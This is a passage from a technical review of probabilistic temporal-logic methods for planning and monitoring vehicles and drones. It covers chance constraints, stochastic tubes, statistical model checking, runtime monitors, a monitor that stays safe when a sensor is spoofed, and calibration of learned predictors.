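Their equal split works poorly for "eventually" and "until". It groups the possible outcomes by the first instant at which the goal condition holds, and requires the same minimum probability for each group. With a threshold of 0.9 and three possible instants, each instant must have at least a 0.3 probability of being the first. A plan that is certain to reach the goal at the earliest of the three therefore fails. Letting the solver choose one instant, and requiring the goal condition to hold then with probability at least 0.9, is simpler and still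 safe.

Even with a cautious approximation, a controller that uses a probability threshold can use less energy than one that plans for the worst case. Farahani and colleagues controlled the temperature of a room for 23 simulated hours with a threshold of 0.9. Over 200 simulations, their controller used 18 percent less fan energy on average than a worst-case controller. However, the approximated constraints had no solution in 6.5 percent of the simulations.

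### Noise that depends on the commands, and noise that jumps

Li and colleagues use StSTL to derive constraints for three kinds of system, two of which have Gaussian noise. In one of those two, the noise can grow with the commands, as when hard braking on a road with uncertain grip makes the car's position less predictable. The standard deviation is then the length of a vector that contains the commands, which gives a cone constraint.

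Many solvers are faster with linear constraints, so Li and colleagues replace the length of the vector with the sum of the absolute values of its components. For a vector with n components, this sum is at least the length and at most √n times the length. For example, if the prediction error has two independent parts, with standard deviations of 0.3 m from the driver ahead and 0.4 m from the car's own braking, the length is 0.5 m and the sum is 0.7 m.

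| Version of the constraint | Standard deviation used | Required mean separation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 m | 3.16 m |
| Cautious: sum of the parts | 0.7 m | 3.63 m |
| Optimistic: sum divided by √2 | 0.495 m | 3.15 m |

Any plan that satisfies the cautious version also satisfies the requirement. If the optimistic version has no solution, no plan can satisfy the requirement. When only the optimistic version has a solution, a satisfying plan may or may not exist, so Li and colleagues refine the approximation with more linear pieces. On a system with 100 state variables, checking whether one contract refines another took about 20 milliseconds, 20 times faster than with the exact constraints.

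The remaining, non-Gaussian kind of noise makes the system jump at random between a few modes, such as "generator working" and "generator failed", with known probabilities. The encoding is exact in this case. Each possible sequence of modes gets its own switch, which is on exactly when the inequality holds in that sequence, and the probabilities of the sequences whose switches are on must add up to at least p. If three sequences have probabilities of 0.95, 0.045 and 0.005, a threshold of 0.99 means the inequality may fail only in the last. Requiring the inequality at every instant for a switch to be on would give an exact threshold for the whole window, although StSTL cannot express such a threshold. The difficulty is the number of sequences, since two modes over 20 steps already produce more than a million.

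In the aircraft example, where the demand for power is Gaussian, Li and colleagues ran 500 simulations and found that, at each instant, the batteries had at least 30 percent charge in over 95 percent of runs. This confirms the requirement they had set for each instant, but doesn't show how many runs stayed at or above 30 percent throughout.

### The right-turn experiment

Sadigh and Kapoor tested their encoding on a traffic problem that needs switches. A car has to turn right at a red light while another car approaches. Its controller is given the other car's position and heading, and treats that car's speed as constant with a Gaussian distribution. The collision rule is an "always" around an "or" of four predicates, one each for being at least 0.4 to the left of the other car, to its right, in front of it or behind it (the paper gives no unit). At least one of the four must hold with probability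 0.8 or more at each instant, so the failure level is 0.2. The plan covers 20 steps of 0.1 s, which gives 80 predicates. If each had a single switch, there would be about 10²⁴ combinations.

The car turned before the other car arrived when the standard deviation of the other car's speed was 0, but waited and turned afterwards when it was 0.4. It waited because the uncertainty required a larger margin. At the end of the two-second plan, the other car's position has a standard deviation of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. A probability of 0.8 requires a margin of 0.84 standard deviations, so the required distance along the other car's path grows from 0.4 to about 1.07.

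The paper's only results are one trajectory for each setting. Sadigh and Kapoor did not count collisions over many random speeds, measure how long the car waited, or compare their controller with one that uses a fixed safety distance. The experiment therefore shows that the encoding can change a decision in a sensible direction, but not how safe the decision was.

The model allows a rough calculation of the risk within one plan. A single random speed determines the whole prediction, so failures at different instants overlap heavily. If the car relies on the same predicate throughout, such as staying behind, all 20 instants are safe together with probability at least 0.8. If it relies on different predicates at different instants, the bound drops to 0.6, because some predicates can fail when the speed is too high and others when it is too low. Both bounds are far too low for real traffic,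 and both depend on the other driver never changing speed.

### Planning inside a tube

The methods so far mostly assume linear dynamics and check the requirement only at sampled instants. Many also plan a fixed sequence of commands, as if the controller could not correct errors on the way, which overstates the uncertainty in distant predictions. Suppose random disturbances alone would give the separation a standard deviation of 0.5√t metres after t seconds, which is 1.58 m after 10 s. If the controller corrects deviations at a rate of 50 percent per second, the standard deviation never rises above 0.5 m. This correction reduces the per-instant margin at the end of the window from 3.7 m to 1.16 m.

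Tube methods include these corrections in the plan. A tube is a region around the planned trajectory that contains the whole actual trajectory with a stated probability. Vlahakis, Lindemann and colleagues used such tubes in 2024 for discrete-time linear systems. Ma, Liu and colleagues extend the idea to continuous-time nonlinear systems in *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*.

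The method shrinks the region for each predicate by an amount set by the tube's radius, so goals become smaller and obstacles larger. If the noise-free plan satisfies a predicate with its region shrunk, every trajectory inside the tube satisfies the original predicate. The operators "and", "or", "always", "eventually" and "until" preserve this property. The whole formula therefore holds with at least the tube's probability, 1 − δ, and there is no need to divide δ among its parts.

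The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The noise is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, and its strength has a known upper limit.
- The starting state is known exactly, and the controller can measure the state as it goes.
- The controlled system is strongly contracting, which means that without noise any two trajectories approach each other at an exponential rate.
- The formula covers a limited time and contains no negation, though one can usually remove negations by reversing inequalities.

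For a constant contraction rate k and noise of strength σ, the radius at time t is

r(t) = σ · (√(1 − e^(−2kt)) + √(e^(2kΔ) − 1)) / √(2k) · √(a₁n + a₂ ln(2T/(δΔ)))

where n is the number of state variables and T is the length of the run. The proof cuts the run into intervals of length Δ, bounds the deviation at the end of each interval and the further drift inside it, and adds up the failure probabilities. The constants are a₁ = ln(1/(1 − θ))/θ and a₂ = 2/θ, and the designer can choose Δ and any θ between 0 and 1 to make the radius as small as possible. Because δ appears inside a logarithm and a square root, a much stricter threshold enlarges the tube only slightly.

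For the car with feedback, k = 0.5, σ = 0.5, n = 1, T = 10 s and δ = 0.01, which gives a smallest radius of about 2.9 m. With δ = 0.0001, the radius is 3.4 m. For the same standard deviation, the equal split over 100 instants needed only 1.86 m, and it would need about five million instants to reach 2.9 m. The older equal-split method therefore gives the smaller margin for a simple linear system with Gaussian noise and a coarse time grid, if it takes feedback into account. The tube is more useful for nonlinear systems and for guarantees that also cover the time between samples, where the older method doesn't apply.

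Ma and colleagues report smaller margins than two earlier methods on a linear example, but the comparison favors their tube for reasons other than its mathematics. Their version of Farahani and colleagues' method has no feedback, so its uncertainty keeps growing. The other earlier method, a discrete-time tube, combines the worst-case disturbances from every step, as if they could all happen together.

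The simulations used δ = 0.001 and four systems, with 10,000 runs each. The table gives the share of runs that satisfied the formula.

| System | Feedback, no margin | Replanning at every step, no margin | Feedback with tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass visiting three goals in order | 0.2% | 21.8% | 100% |
| Wheeled car between three obstacles | 2.6% | 22.4% | 100% |
| Aircraft moving in a vertical plane | 34.6% | 9.0% | 100% |
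| Quadrotor between two obstacles | 50.0% | 77.6% | 100% |

The low numbers are not surprising, because the optimal plan without a margin tends to pass along the edge of an obstacle or barely enter a goal, where a small disturbance can cause a failure. The table shows that replanning can't replace a margin, but it doesn't compare the tube with a replanning controller that has its own probability threshold. If the true failure probability had been 0.001, about 10 runs in each set of 10,000 would have failed, so the tube is probably larger than necessary.

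The software checks less than the theorem requires. It designs the feedback from a linear approximation of the dynamics along the plan, and it checks the formula only every 0.05 or 0.1 s, so a plan could pass through the corner of an obstacle between two checks. A finer time grid reduces this risk. The plan also depends on the tube's radius, which depends on the feedback, which in turn depends on the plan. To handle this circularity, Ma and colleagues either repeat the calculation until the radius used for planning is at least as large as the one the feedback achieves, or fix the contraction rate in advance and accept a larger margin.

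They also tested the method on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The planner modeled it as a simple vehicle with a forward speed and a turning rate, and treated the effect of its footsteps as noise. One task was to reach a goal between obstacles, and the other was to visit one region before another. All 5,000 simulated runs and all 50 real runs of each task succeeded. Fifty successes are weak evidence for a very small failure probability, because a robot that fails in 2 percent of runs would still complete 50 in a row about a third of the time. They set the noise level by measuring how far the simulated robot's motion differed from the simple model's predictions, so the accuracy of the computed probability for the real robot depends on how well those measurements represent its errors.

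## Checking the requirement by simulation and during operation

The Unitree robot's 50 successful runs did not show how many runs would be enough. Engineers answer such questions with statistical model checking, in which they simulate a system many times, test the formula on each run and infer the probability that it holds. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) treats each run as the toss of a biased coin that comes up "satisfied" with a fixed but unknown probability. For the following car, a run covers ten seconds from a given traffic situation and succeeds if the separation is at least 2 m at all 100 instants.

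Each run passes or fails on all 100 instants together, so the fraction of runs that pass directly estimates the probability for the whole window, even if the instants depend on one another. The runs must be independent, which the 360 windows in one hour of driving are not, because they share a driver, a road and the weather.

### How many runs are enough

The simplest test requires a series of runs without failure. If the true probability of success is 0.99, n runs all succeed with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 0.05 at n = 299. So 299 runs without a failure support a threshold of 0.99 at 95 percent confidence. This confidence level means that a system below the threshold would pass the test less than 5 percent of the time, not that the system meets the threshold with probability 0.95.

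| Success probability to support | Runs needed without a failure | Simulated driving time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 299 | 50 minutes |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 8.3 hours |
| 0.9999 | 29,956 | 3.5 days |
| 0.999999 | about 3 million | 347 days |
| One failure in a million hours | about 1.1 billion | 340 years |

A good system can easily fail this test. One with a true probability of 0.995 completes 299 runs without a failure only 22 percent of the time. Allowing one failure in 473 runs, or two in 628, gives the same confidence and lets good systems pass more often. The engineer has to choose the plan before the first run, because if a team starts again after every failed attempt, a system just below 0.99 has about a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten attempts.

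To estimate the probability instead of testing it against a threshold, one can use Hoeffding's bound. It guarantees an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ after

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. For an error of 0.01 at 95 percent confidence, this gives 18,445 runs. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval instead, which uses the exact binomial distribution. It needs at most 9,701 runs for the same error, and fewer when the probability is close to 0 or 1. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the Clopper–Pearson interval always lies inside Hoeffding's for the same data.

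The difference matters at a threshold of 0.99, where an error of 0.01 is as large as the whole permitted failure probability. Suppose 148 of 18,445 runs fail, which gives an estimate of 0.992. Hoeffding's interval runs from 0.982 to 1, so the true probability could be above or below the threshold. The Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 0.991 to 0.993, which is entirely above the threshold, so we can conclude that the requirement is met.

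Budde and colleagues call a method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as stated, whatever the true value is. Several popular methods achieve this only on average over all possible values. Even a sound method loses its guarantee if the user recalculates the interval after every run and stops once it is narrow enough, because the stopping time then depends on the results. In their survey of tools' default settings, 5 of 8 used a sound method when the user fixed the number of runs, but only 2 of 10 did when the user fixed the precision.

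No number of simulation runs can establish a hard clause. If the braking command stays within 4 m/s² in 299 runs, that supports a probability of 0.99 that it will stay within the limit, but doesn't show that it always will. Engineers have to establish the limit in the code that issues the command. Simulation also can't handle behavior without a known distribution. If a designer knows only that the driver ahead can brake at up to 8 m/s², the simulator has no distribution to sample from, and Legay and Delahaye warn that the method doesn't apply to models with such open choices. In their experiments, Budde and colleagues resolved every open choice uniformly at random. For the car, this would make an emergency stop as common as light braking, so the result would depend on made-up driver behavior.

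### Stopping early

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test does allow a look at the results after every run. The user picks two probabilities, a good one p₀ and a bad one p₁, and accepts either answer if the truth lies between them. The test then tracks how much better the bad value explains the results than the good one:

R = (p₁ / p₀)^successes × ((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))^failures

The test rejects the system when R reaches (1 − β)/α and accepts it when R falls to β/(1 − α), where α is the intended probability of rejecting a good system and β is the intended probability of accepting a bad one. Legay and Delahaye reverse these two rules, so a programmer who copied them would accept the bad systems. *A Probabilistic Temporal Logic with Frequency Operators and Its Model Checking* (2011) uses the inverse ratio and gives the correct rules for it.

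To certify a probability of at least 0.99, the bad value p₁ has to be 0.99, although many descriptions put the threshold in the middle of the gap between p₁ and p₀. With p₀ = 0.995 and both error probabilities at 0.05, R starts at 1, and the test accepts the system when R falls to 1/19 or rejects it when R reaches 19. Each success multiplies R by about 0.995 and each failure by 2. A system passes after 585 runs if none fail, and each failure adds about 138 runs. Five failures in the first 100 runs are enough for rejection. Wald's approximation gives an average of about 1,700 runs if the true probability is 0.995 and 1,400 if it is 0.99. A plan with a fixed number of runs and the same error probabilities needs about 3,100.

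The two limits on R are approximate. Legay and Delahaye give an example where the intended error probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1, but theory guarantees only that they are at most 0.222 and 0.125. In 10,000 repetitions, the actual error rates were about 0.175 and 0.082.

A probability operator inside a temporal formula greatly increases the number of simulation runs needed to test it. The driving requirement always[0, 60] P≥0.99(always[0, 10] no collision) means that at every instant of the next minute, the probability of avoiding a collision for the following 10 seconds must be at least 0.99. Each instant therefore needs its own set of simulated futures. At steps of 0.1 s and 299 runs per instant, testing a single simulated minute takes about 180,000 runs. Legay and Delahaye note that the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of nested tests, and that the known methods work only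 if the future depends on the current state alone.

### Rare failures

Three million runs may be feasible for a simple model, but not for a detailed traffic simulator. According to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), highly reliable systems have failure probabilities from 10⁻³ down to 10⁻²⁰ or lower. There are two main ways to estimate such small probabilities. Importance sampling changes the model so that failures happen more often, and corrects the estimate for the change. Importance splitting keeps the model unchanged and concentrates the computing effort on runs that come close to failure.

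*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) uses the robustness of an STL formula to decide which runs are close. For the separation clause, robustness is the lowest separation in the run minus 2 m. The method works as follows:

1. Simulate 1,000 runs and choose a robustness level that, say, 100 of them fall below.
2. Discard the other 900. Replace each with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor up to the moment when that survivor first fell below the level, and simulate the rest afresh.
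3. Repeat with lower and lower levels until the level is zero, where the runs violate the formula.
4. Multiply the fractions of runs that passed each level.

If there are six levels and one run in ten passes each level, 5,500 runs, most of them partial, give an estimate of 0.1⁶, or one in a million. In the ideal case, the standard error is about 23 percent of the estimate, and plain simulation would need more than 18 million runs to match that. The real error is larger because the copies share their early history.

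Splitting relies on failures that build up gradually and on randomness that continues during the run. If a sensor cuts out without warning, robustness doesn't fall beforehand, so the method has no runs close to failure to copy. Sadigh and Kapoor's right-turn model draws the other car's speed once at the start, so copies made later would all end the same way. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that the choice of levels also strongly affects efficiency.

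### SENTIL

Quansah and Bonnah's tool, SENTIL, offers fixed-size sampling, Wald's test and splitting, and can also run alongside a live system. It first needs a model of the sensor's errors, which it fits to recorded pairs of true values and readings. The user decides whether errors add to the true value, as thermal noise does, or multiply it, as radio fading does. SENTIL then fits a standard distribution or a mixture of Gaussians to the recorded errors, or draws from the errors themselves. During operation, it generates many possible true signals around the readings, computes the robustness of each and reports the share with positive robustness.

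This probability describes what the true signal may have been, given the readings. If a radar with a standard deviation of 0.2 m reads 2.3 m, the true separation is at least 2 m with probability 0.93. The probability doesn't account for what the driver ahead will do next. To give a verdict on the next ten seconds, the monitor must either wait for those readings or use another model to simulate possible futures.

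The main driving example needs the second kind of probability. Quansah and Bonnah connected SENTIL to the Apollo driving software in CARLA, a driving simulator. After 347 seconds, at a crowded intersection, the car was still within its hard limit on sideways error, but the estimated probability of avoiding a collision for ten seconds had fallen to 0.94 because pedestrians might move into its path. The car slowed down, and the probability rose back above the 0.99 threshold within 1.8 seconds. SENTIL's noise model describes sensors, not pedestrians, so the accuracy of the 0.94 estimate depends on the pedestrian predictions used to calculate it.

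Even for sensor noise, the fitted model is incomplete because it pools the recorded errors without regard to their order. It can't distinguish a radar whose error changes with every reading from one that reads 0.3 m too high all day, though the two can have the same spread of errors and very different chances of a violation somewhere in a window.

In a medical example, an insulin pump has to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 24 hours with probability at least 0.999, where the probability is taken over patients. Quansah and Bonnah simulated 1,000 combinations of bodily and sensor characteristics and found that violations had a probability of 0.043 in a group with high insulin sensitivity and fast carbohydrate absorption. They then made the controller less aggressive and reported that this restored safety for all combinations. But by the binomial calculation above, 1,000 runs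 without a failure support a probability of only 0.997, and 0.999 would take 2,995 runs. The combinations also covered the plausible ranges evenly, so the share of combinations that meet the requirement may differ from the share of real patients for whom it would be met.

### A fast sliding minimum

A monitor has to recompute the lowest separation in the window whenever a reading arrives. To avoid searching all 100 values each time, SENTIL keeps a short list of the readings that could still become the minimum. When a new reading arrives, the algorithm deletes all larger values from the back of the list, because they are older and will leave the window first. It also deletes readings at the front that have left the window. The first reading in the list is then always the minimum.

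The five separation samples from the first table, with a window of two seconds, show the procedure.

| Time | New reading | List afterwards | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 1 s | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 s | 2.9 | 2.3, 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 3 s | 3.4 | 2.3, 2.9, 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 4 s | 3.1 | 2.9, 3.1 | 2.9 |

Each reading enters the list once and leaves it at most once, so the average work per reading does not depend on the length of the window. Quansah and Bonnah proved the algorithm correct and checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

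The paper compares SENTIL with RTAMT, a monitor for ordinary STL, and with UPPAAL-SMC, a statistical model checker. It reports that SENTIL is faster, but the speedups given in the text differ from those in the tables.

| Comparison | Speedup in the text | Speedup in the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| RTAMT, five formulas on 100,000 readings | 14 to 31 times | 35 to 63 times |
| UPPAAL-SMC, where both tools finished | 150 to 3,000 times, with one exception | 154 and 2,945 times, and three times slower on a queueing model |
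| Overall | 10 to 1,000 times in the abstract, 10 to 10,000 in the conclusion | from 0.3 to about 2,900 times |

The measured times are the better guide, and they show that much of SENTIL's advantage over UPPAAL-SMC comes from using a graphics processor. On ordinary processors, SENTIL was faster on two models, by factors of 25 and 32. UPPAAL-SMC did not finish two other models within three hours.

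SENTIL reports its probabilities with Wilson intervals, which are approximate and classed as unsound by Budde and colleagues. In Quansah and Bonnah's test with 100 samples per estimate, intervals with a nominal coverage of 95 percent contained the true value in 93.6 to 94.1 percent of trials for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. A second table gives conflicting figures of 94.9 to 95.4 percent for the same nominal level. The test stopped at 0.9, well below the thresholds that safety requirements use. At 0.99, a one-sided Wilson bound would accept a system after 268 runs without a failure instead of the 299 that an exact bound requires, and a system just below the threshold would pass 6.8 percent of the time instead of 5. SENTIL also offers Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are the safer choice here.

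Quansah and Bonnah tested SENTIL on the road in an autonomous vehicle, running it on a Raspberry Pi 4, a computer that costs about $55. Over two hours and 87 km, it evaluated 60 formulas 85 times a second, and its slowest cycle took 11.09 ms, just under the 11.76 ms deadline. It reported 23 violations, three of which involved collision probabilities. The drive shows that the computation is fast enough, but checking whether the 23 alarms were correct would require an independent record of the true distances.

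Running a check more often also produces more errors. If a check runs ten times a second and its interval is wrong 5 percent of the time, it gives an average of 1,800 wrong intervals an hour.

### Formulas about estimates and predictions

ProbSTL, the logic that Tiger and Heintz designed for monitoring robots, avoids sampling where it can. It takes its probabilities from the software that already estimates the robot's position, usually a Kalman filter, which combines noisy readings with a model of motion and outputs a Gaussian distribution. The logic's main novelty is that a formula can say which moment a value belongs to and when the software estimated it. Altitude(0|0) is the current altitude according to current data, and altitude(2|0) is the altitude in two seconds as predicted now. A drone that must stay above people's heads can then have an early warning:

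always (P(altitude(2|0) > 3 m) ≥ 0.99)

Tiger and Heintz check such formulas by progression, the rewriting method that turned "for the next 10 s" into "for the next 9.9 s". It also handles nested rules. Suppose a drone that leaves its permitted area must be back within 4 s, and readings arrive once a second:

always (not inside → eventually[0 s, 4 s] inside)

If the drone is outside at second 10, the monitor keeps the rule and adds an obligation, "eventually[0 s, 3 s] inside". If the drone is still outside at second 11, the monitor shortens this obligation to "eventually[0 s, 2 s] inside" and adds a new three-second one. A reading inside the area fulfills both, and the monitor removes them. If the drone is still outside at second 14, the oldest obligation has expired and the whole formula becomes false. The monitor only needs to store the current formula, not the whole flight. In theory that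 formula can grow exponentially, but earlier work found this is not a problem in typical applications.

In ProbSTL, "inside" means that the probability of being inside is above 0.95, so the core language sets a threshold for each instant, as Sadigh and Kapoor's PrSTL does. Users can also add new kinds of events that involve several random quantities. For example, they could set a single threshold for the event that all 100 predicted separations are at least 2 m, but the estimation software would then have to supply the joint distribution of those separations.

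Sampling limits what any such monitor can detect. With a reading every 0.1 s, only violations that last at least 0.1 s are certain to appear in noise-free readings, and the alarm can be late by up to 0.1 s plus computing time. Tiger and Heintz show that checking estimates between the readings also reveals shorter violations. This works only if the estimated probability of being safe is never higher than the true probability, and it causes more false alarms.

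### How well the monitors work

In Tiger and Heintz's first experiment, a simulated drone moves up and down around its altitude limit of 3 m for 300 seconds. The standard deviation of its sensor swings between 1 cm and 40 cm every three seconds. They compared four rules for deciding that the drone is high enough.

| Rule | Violations missed | False alarms when the altitude was safe |
|---|---|---|
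| Reading above 3 m | 31.7% | 7.4% |
| Estimated mean above 3 m | 13.3% | 6.5% |
| Estimated mean above 3.784 m | 0% | 65.6% |
| P(altitude > 3 m) > 0.95 | 0.15% | 18.7% |

The probability rule catches almost as many violations as the fixed margin, with less than a third of the false alarms, because its margin shrinks when the sensor is accurate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fixed margin, because Tiger and Heintz calculated its 0.784 m from a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5 percent on each side. A one-sided probability of 0.95 at the largest sensor error needs only 0.66 m, which would have caused fewer false alarms.

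The second experiment used a detailed flight simulator and a no-fly zone. One formula required the drone to be inside its permitted area, and another required its predicted position one second later to be inside that area. In one case, the drone flew quickly toward the zone and braked to a stop 1.5 m short of it. The Kalman filter assumed constant speed, so its predictions overshot, and the second formula raised a false alarm.

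A further formula detects this kind of error. It compares the drone's current position with the prediction from one second ago:

P(position(0|0) lies within the 95% interval of position(0|−1)) ≥ 0.95

Tiger and Heintz, in *Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic for Predictive Stream Reasoning*, call such formulas introspective, because they check whether the system's own predictions are reliable. The formula failed in the braking case and in another where the drone suddenly flew back to the permitted area at high speed. A failure doesn't identify its cause. The filter may underestimate how quickly the drone can maneuver, the controller may be flying it too aggressively, or wind may be pushing it.

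The formula requires the position to lie within a 95 percent interval in both horizontal directions. Even perfectly calibrated predictions with independent errors would meet this requirement only about 90 percent of the time (0.95²), so a single failure is weak evidence of a bad model. Passing at every reading would require intervals that are far too wide, so it makes more sense to count failures over many predictions. For the car's ten-second window, the prediction for the far end can be checked only ten seconds later.

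### When the sensor may be biased

Comparing predictions with later estimates can't reveal an error that affects both in the same way. Yan and colleagues deal with a deliberate version of this problem, in which an attacker shifts position readings to make a drone appear farther from a no-fly zone than it is. Their monitor receives a reading from a vulnerable sensor every 0.2 s and one from a protected but noisier sensor every second. It assumes that the attacker can shift a reading by at most 18 mm, which is a plausible scale for their test arena, 2 m on each side. Each assessment has four steps:

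1. A Kalman filter predicts the drone's position from the protected readings only.
2. The monitor compares the vulnerable reading with this prediction. It keeps every bias that is within the physical limit and would leave a plausible amount of ordinary noise.
3. For each remaining bias, it corrects the reading and computes the probability that the drone is in the zone or its safety margin.
4. It reports the highest of these probabilities.

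Suppose, in one dimension, that a reading places the drone 20 mm farther from the zone than predicted, and that the difference between reading and prediction normally has a standard deviation of 8 mm. At a level of 99.5 percent, ordinary noise can account for up to 22.5 mm in either direction, so the bias lies between −2.5 and 42.5 mm. The physical limit lowers the upper end to 18 mm. In the worst case, the bias is 18 mm and the corrected reading is only 2 mm farther from the zone than predicted.

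The monitor does this even when the reading looks normal. A conventional detector raises an alarm if a reading differs too much from the prediction, but an attacker can keep the difference just below the alarm threshold. The vulnerable readings also never enter the filter, so a successful attack on one reading can't distort later predictions.

At each instant, the reported risk is at least as high as the true risk with probability at least 0.99, provided that the noise is Gaussian with the stated size and the limit on the bias is correct. Half of the allowed error probability of 0.01 covers the chance that the true bias is outside the range the monitor keeps. The other half covers error in the numerical calculation of the highest probability, which uses random draws and Clopper–Pearson bounds.

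In 2,000 simulated runs under eight attack conditions, the range contained the true bias in 99.10 to 99.85 percent of cases. The target was 99.5 percent, and chance can explain the small shortfall at the lower end. When Yan and colleagues let the filter use the corrupted readings, that share fell to 52.55 percent under a strong attack.

A larger comparison covered 100 combinations of bias and noise. During attacks, the monitor understated the risk in 0.027 percent of assessments, against about 28 percent for two standard filters with protection against suspicious readings. A version that used the cautious calculation only after an alarm did little better than the filters, at 27 percent. These rates count every understatement, however small. In a separate test with irregular zones, Yan and colleagues counted only understatements of more than one percentage point. By that count, one of the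 standard filters had a rate of 2.2 percent and the monitor had none, but the monitor's caution made it overstate the risk by about four percentage points on average. All these figures come from simulations that follow the monitor's own model of motion and noise, so they show how well it handles a biased sensor but don't test how it performs when that model is wrong.

According to the paper, the guarantee covers each risk estimate, not intrusion over the whole trajectory. The guarantee that every estimate is high enough also weakens over time. Ten seconds contain 50 assessments, with a combined error budget of 50 × 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.255, so the guaranteed probability that all 50 estimates are high enough is only 0.745. A stricter setting for each instant can raise that probability, but the 50 separate estimates still don't give the risk of intrusion over the whole ten seconds.

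Suppose the true risk is 4 percent at each of the 50 instants and the monitor reports it exactly. The probability that the drone is in the zone or its margin at some point could then be anywhere from 4 to 100 percent. The monitor would give no warning even at 100 percent, because it treats a risk below 5 percent at any single instant as low. To find the probability for the whole ten seconds, an operator would have to simulate complete trajectories from the current estimate and count how many enter the zone.

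## Getting probabilities from learned perception and prediction

The calculations so far assumed a standard deviation for the predicted separation, such as 0.5 m. In a real car, this number often comes from a learned component, such as a neural network that detects vehicles in camera images or predicts where they will go. The chance constraint is calculated as if this number were correct. If it is too small, the controller can satisfy the formula at every step and still violate the 2 m limit far more often than the threshold allows.

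### A classifier inside the formula

Sadigh and Kapoor designed PrSTL for learned components. Their drone doesn't know where the ceiling is, so it senses a grid of points around its body and labels each one 1 for an obstacle or −1 for free space. A Bayesian classifier looks for a boundary that separates the two kinds of point. Instead of choosing one boundary, it gives every candidate a probability:

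p(w | labels) ∝ p(w) × ∏ I[sign(wᵀxᵢ) = tᵢ]

Here w is a list of weights that defines a candidate boundary, and p(w) is its probability before any data is seen. The sensed points are xᵢ and their labels are tᵢ. I is 1 if the candidate agrees with the label and 0 if it doesn't.

In a one-dimensional version, suppose the ceiling is equally likely to be at any height from 0 to 3 m, and the drone has found free space up to 1 m. The ceiling must then be between 1 and 3 m, so a height of 1.1 m is free with probability 1.9 / 2 = 0.95. If the drone then senses an obstacle at 1.06 m, the ceiling must be between 1 and 1.06 m, and the highest point that is free with probability 0.95 drops to 1.003 m.

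The rule assumes every label is correct. A single false "free" label at 1.5 m would eliminate all candidates below that height, including the true one.

In three dimensions, Sadigh and Kapoor approximate the distribution over the classifier's weights by a Gaussian with mean w̄ and covariance Σ. The classifier's score at a point x is then Gaussian, with mean w̄ᵀx and variance xᵀΣx, and the cone constraint depends only on these two numbers. The drone updates w̄ and Σ at every step, which changes the region the formula permits without changing the formula's wording. The published predicate multiplies the weights by the three coordinates alone, so every candidate boundary would pass through the origin, where the drone starts. Representing a flat ceiling overhead also requires a constant term.

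### The flight under the ceiling

The drone had to take off, fly under the ceiling and land at a point one unit away along each horizontal axis. The 0.95 requirement began 0.1 s after the start, so that the drone could collect some data first.

Those data were not enough, so the first plan passed through the real ceiling. In the earlier version of their paper, Sadigh and Kapoor state that the believed ceiling started above the real one. The plan still met the 0.95 condition because the believed ceiling already included the safety margin of 1.645 standard deviations. Snapshots at 0.18, 0.63 and 1.02 s show the believed ceiling moving and the path changing with it until the drone landed safely. Sadigh and Kapoor note that the drone would have hit the ceiling if it had kept to its first estimate.

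The drone avoided a collision because the new data arrived before it reached the dangerous part of the plan. The correction could have come too late if the ceiling had been lower or the drone faster. The formula also did nothing to encourage taking readings before flying, and the drone got the useful ones only because it was moving toward the goal.

In *Active Perception and Control from Temporal Logic Specifications*, Rodrigues da Silva, Kurtz and Lin (2019) write formulas that place thresholds on a robot's belief about its state. Their planner searches for paths along which sensor readings will reduce the uncertainty in that belief. But the variance in their model depends on where the robot takes readings, not on the values it reads, so a biased sensor would make the robot more confident in a wrong position.

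### Belief and frequency

The ceiling did not move during the flight, so the first plan either passed through it or didn't. The 0.95 was a degree of belief based on the classifier's starting assumptions and the labels so far. A requirement that a drone hit the ceiling in at most 5 percent of flights instead limits how often collisions actually happen.

The classifier's probabilities match actual frequencies if its assumptions match the places where the drone flies. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the drone works in many buildings whose ceiling heights are spread evenly between 0 and 3 m. Among flights in which it has found free space up to exactly 1 m, a plan to fly at 1.1 m hits the ceiling in 5 percent of cases. In a basement where the ceiling is at 1.05 m everywhere, the same plan always hits it, but the classifier still computes a 0.95 probability of avoiding it.

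One flight can't show which case applies, so we have to compare many stated probabilities with what happened. A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events occur. For example, the true future should lie within its 90 percent bounds 90 percent of the time. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) finds little research on calibration in motion prediction.

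### Testing calibration

For yes-or-no events, the usual calibration test groups predictions by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its success rate. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to object detectors, where success means that a detected object is really there. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and success rate, weighted by group size. Suppose 800 detections have an average confidence of 0.9 and 85 percent are correct, while another 200 have an average confidence of 0.6 and 70 percent are correct. The error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06.

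For measured quantities such as separation, calibration can be checked by dividing each prediction error by the standard deviation that the predictor gave for that case. If the predictions are Gaussian and calibrated, 68 percent of the results lie between −1 and 1, and 95 percent between −1.96 and 1.96. Beemelmanns and colleagues compare the expected and actual shares at every level from 0 to 100 percent and call the average gap the miscalibration area. This area is 12.6 percent if the errors are Gaussian but 1.5 times as widely spread as the predictor stated.

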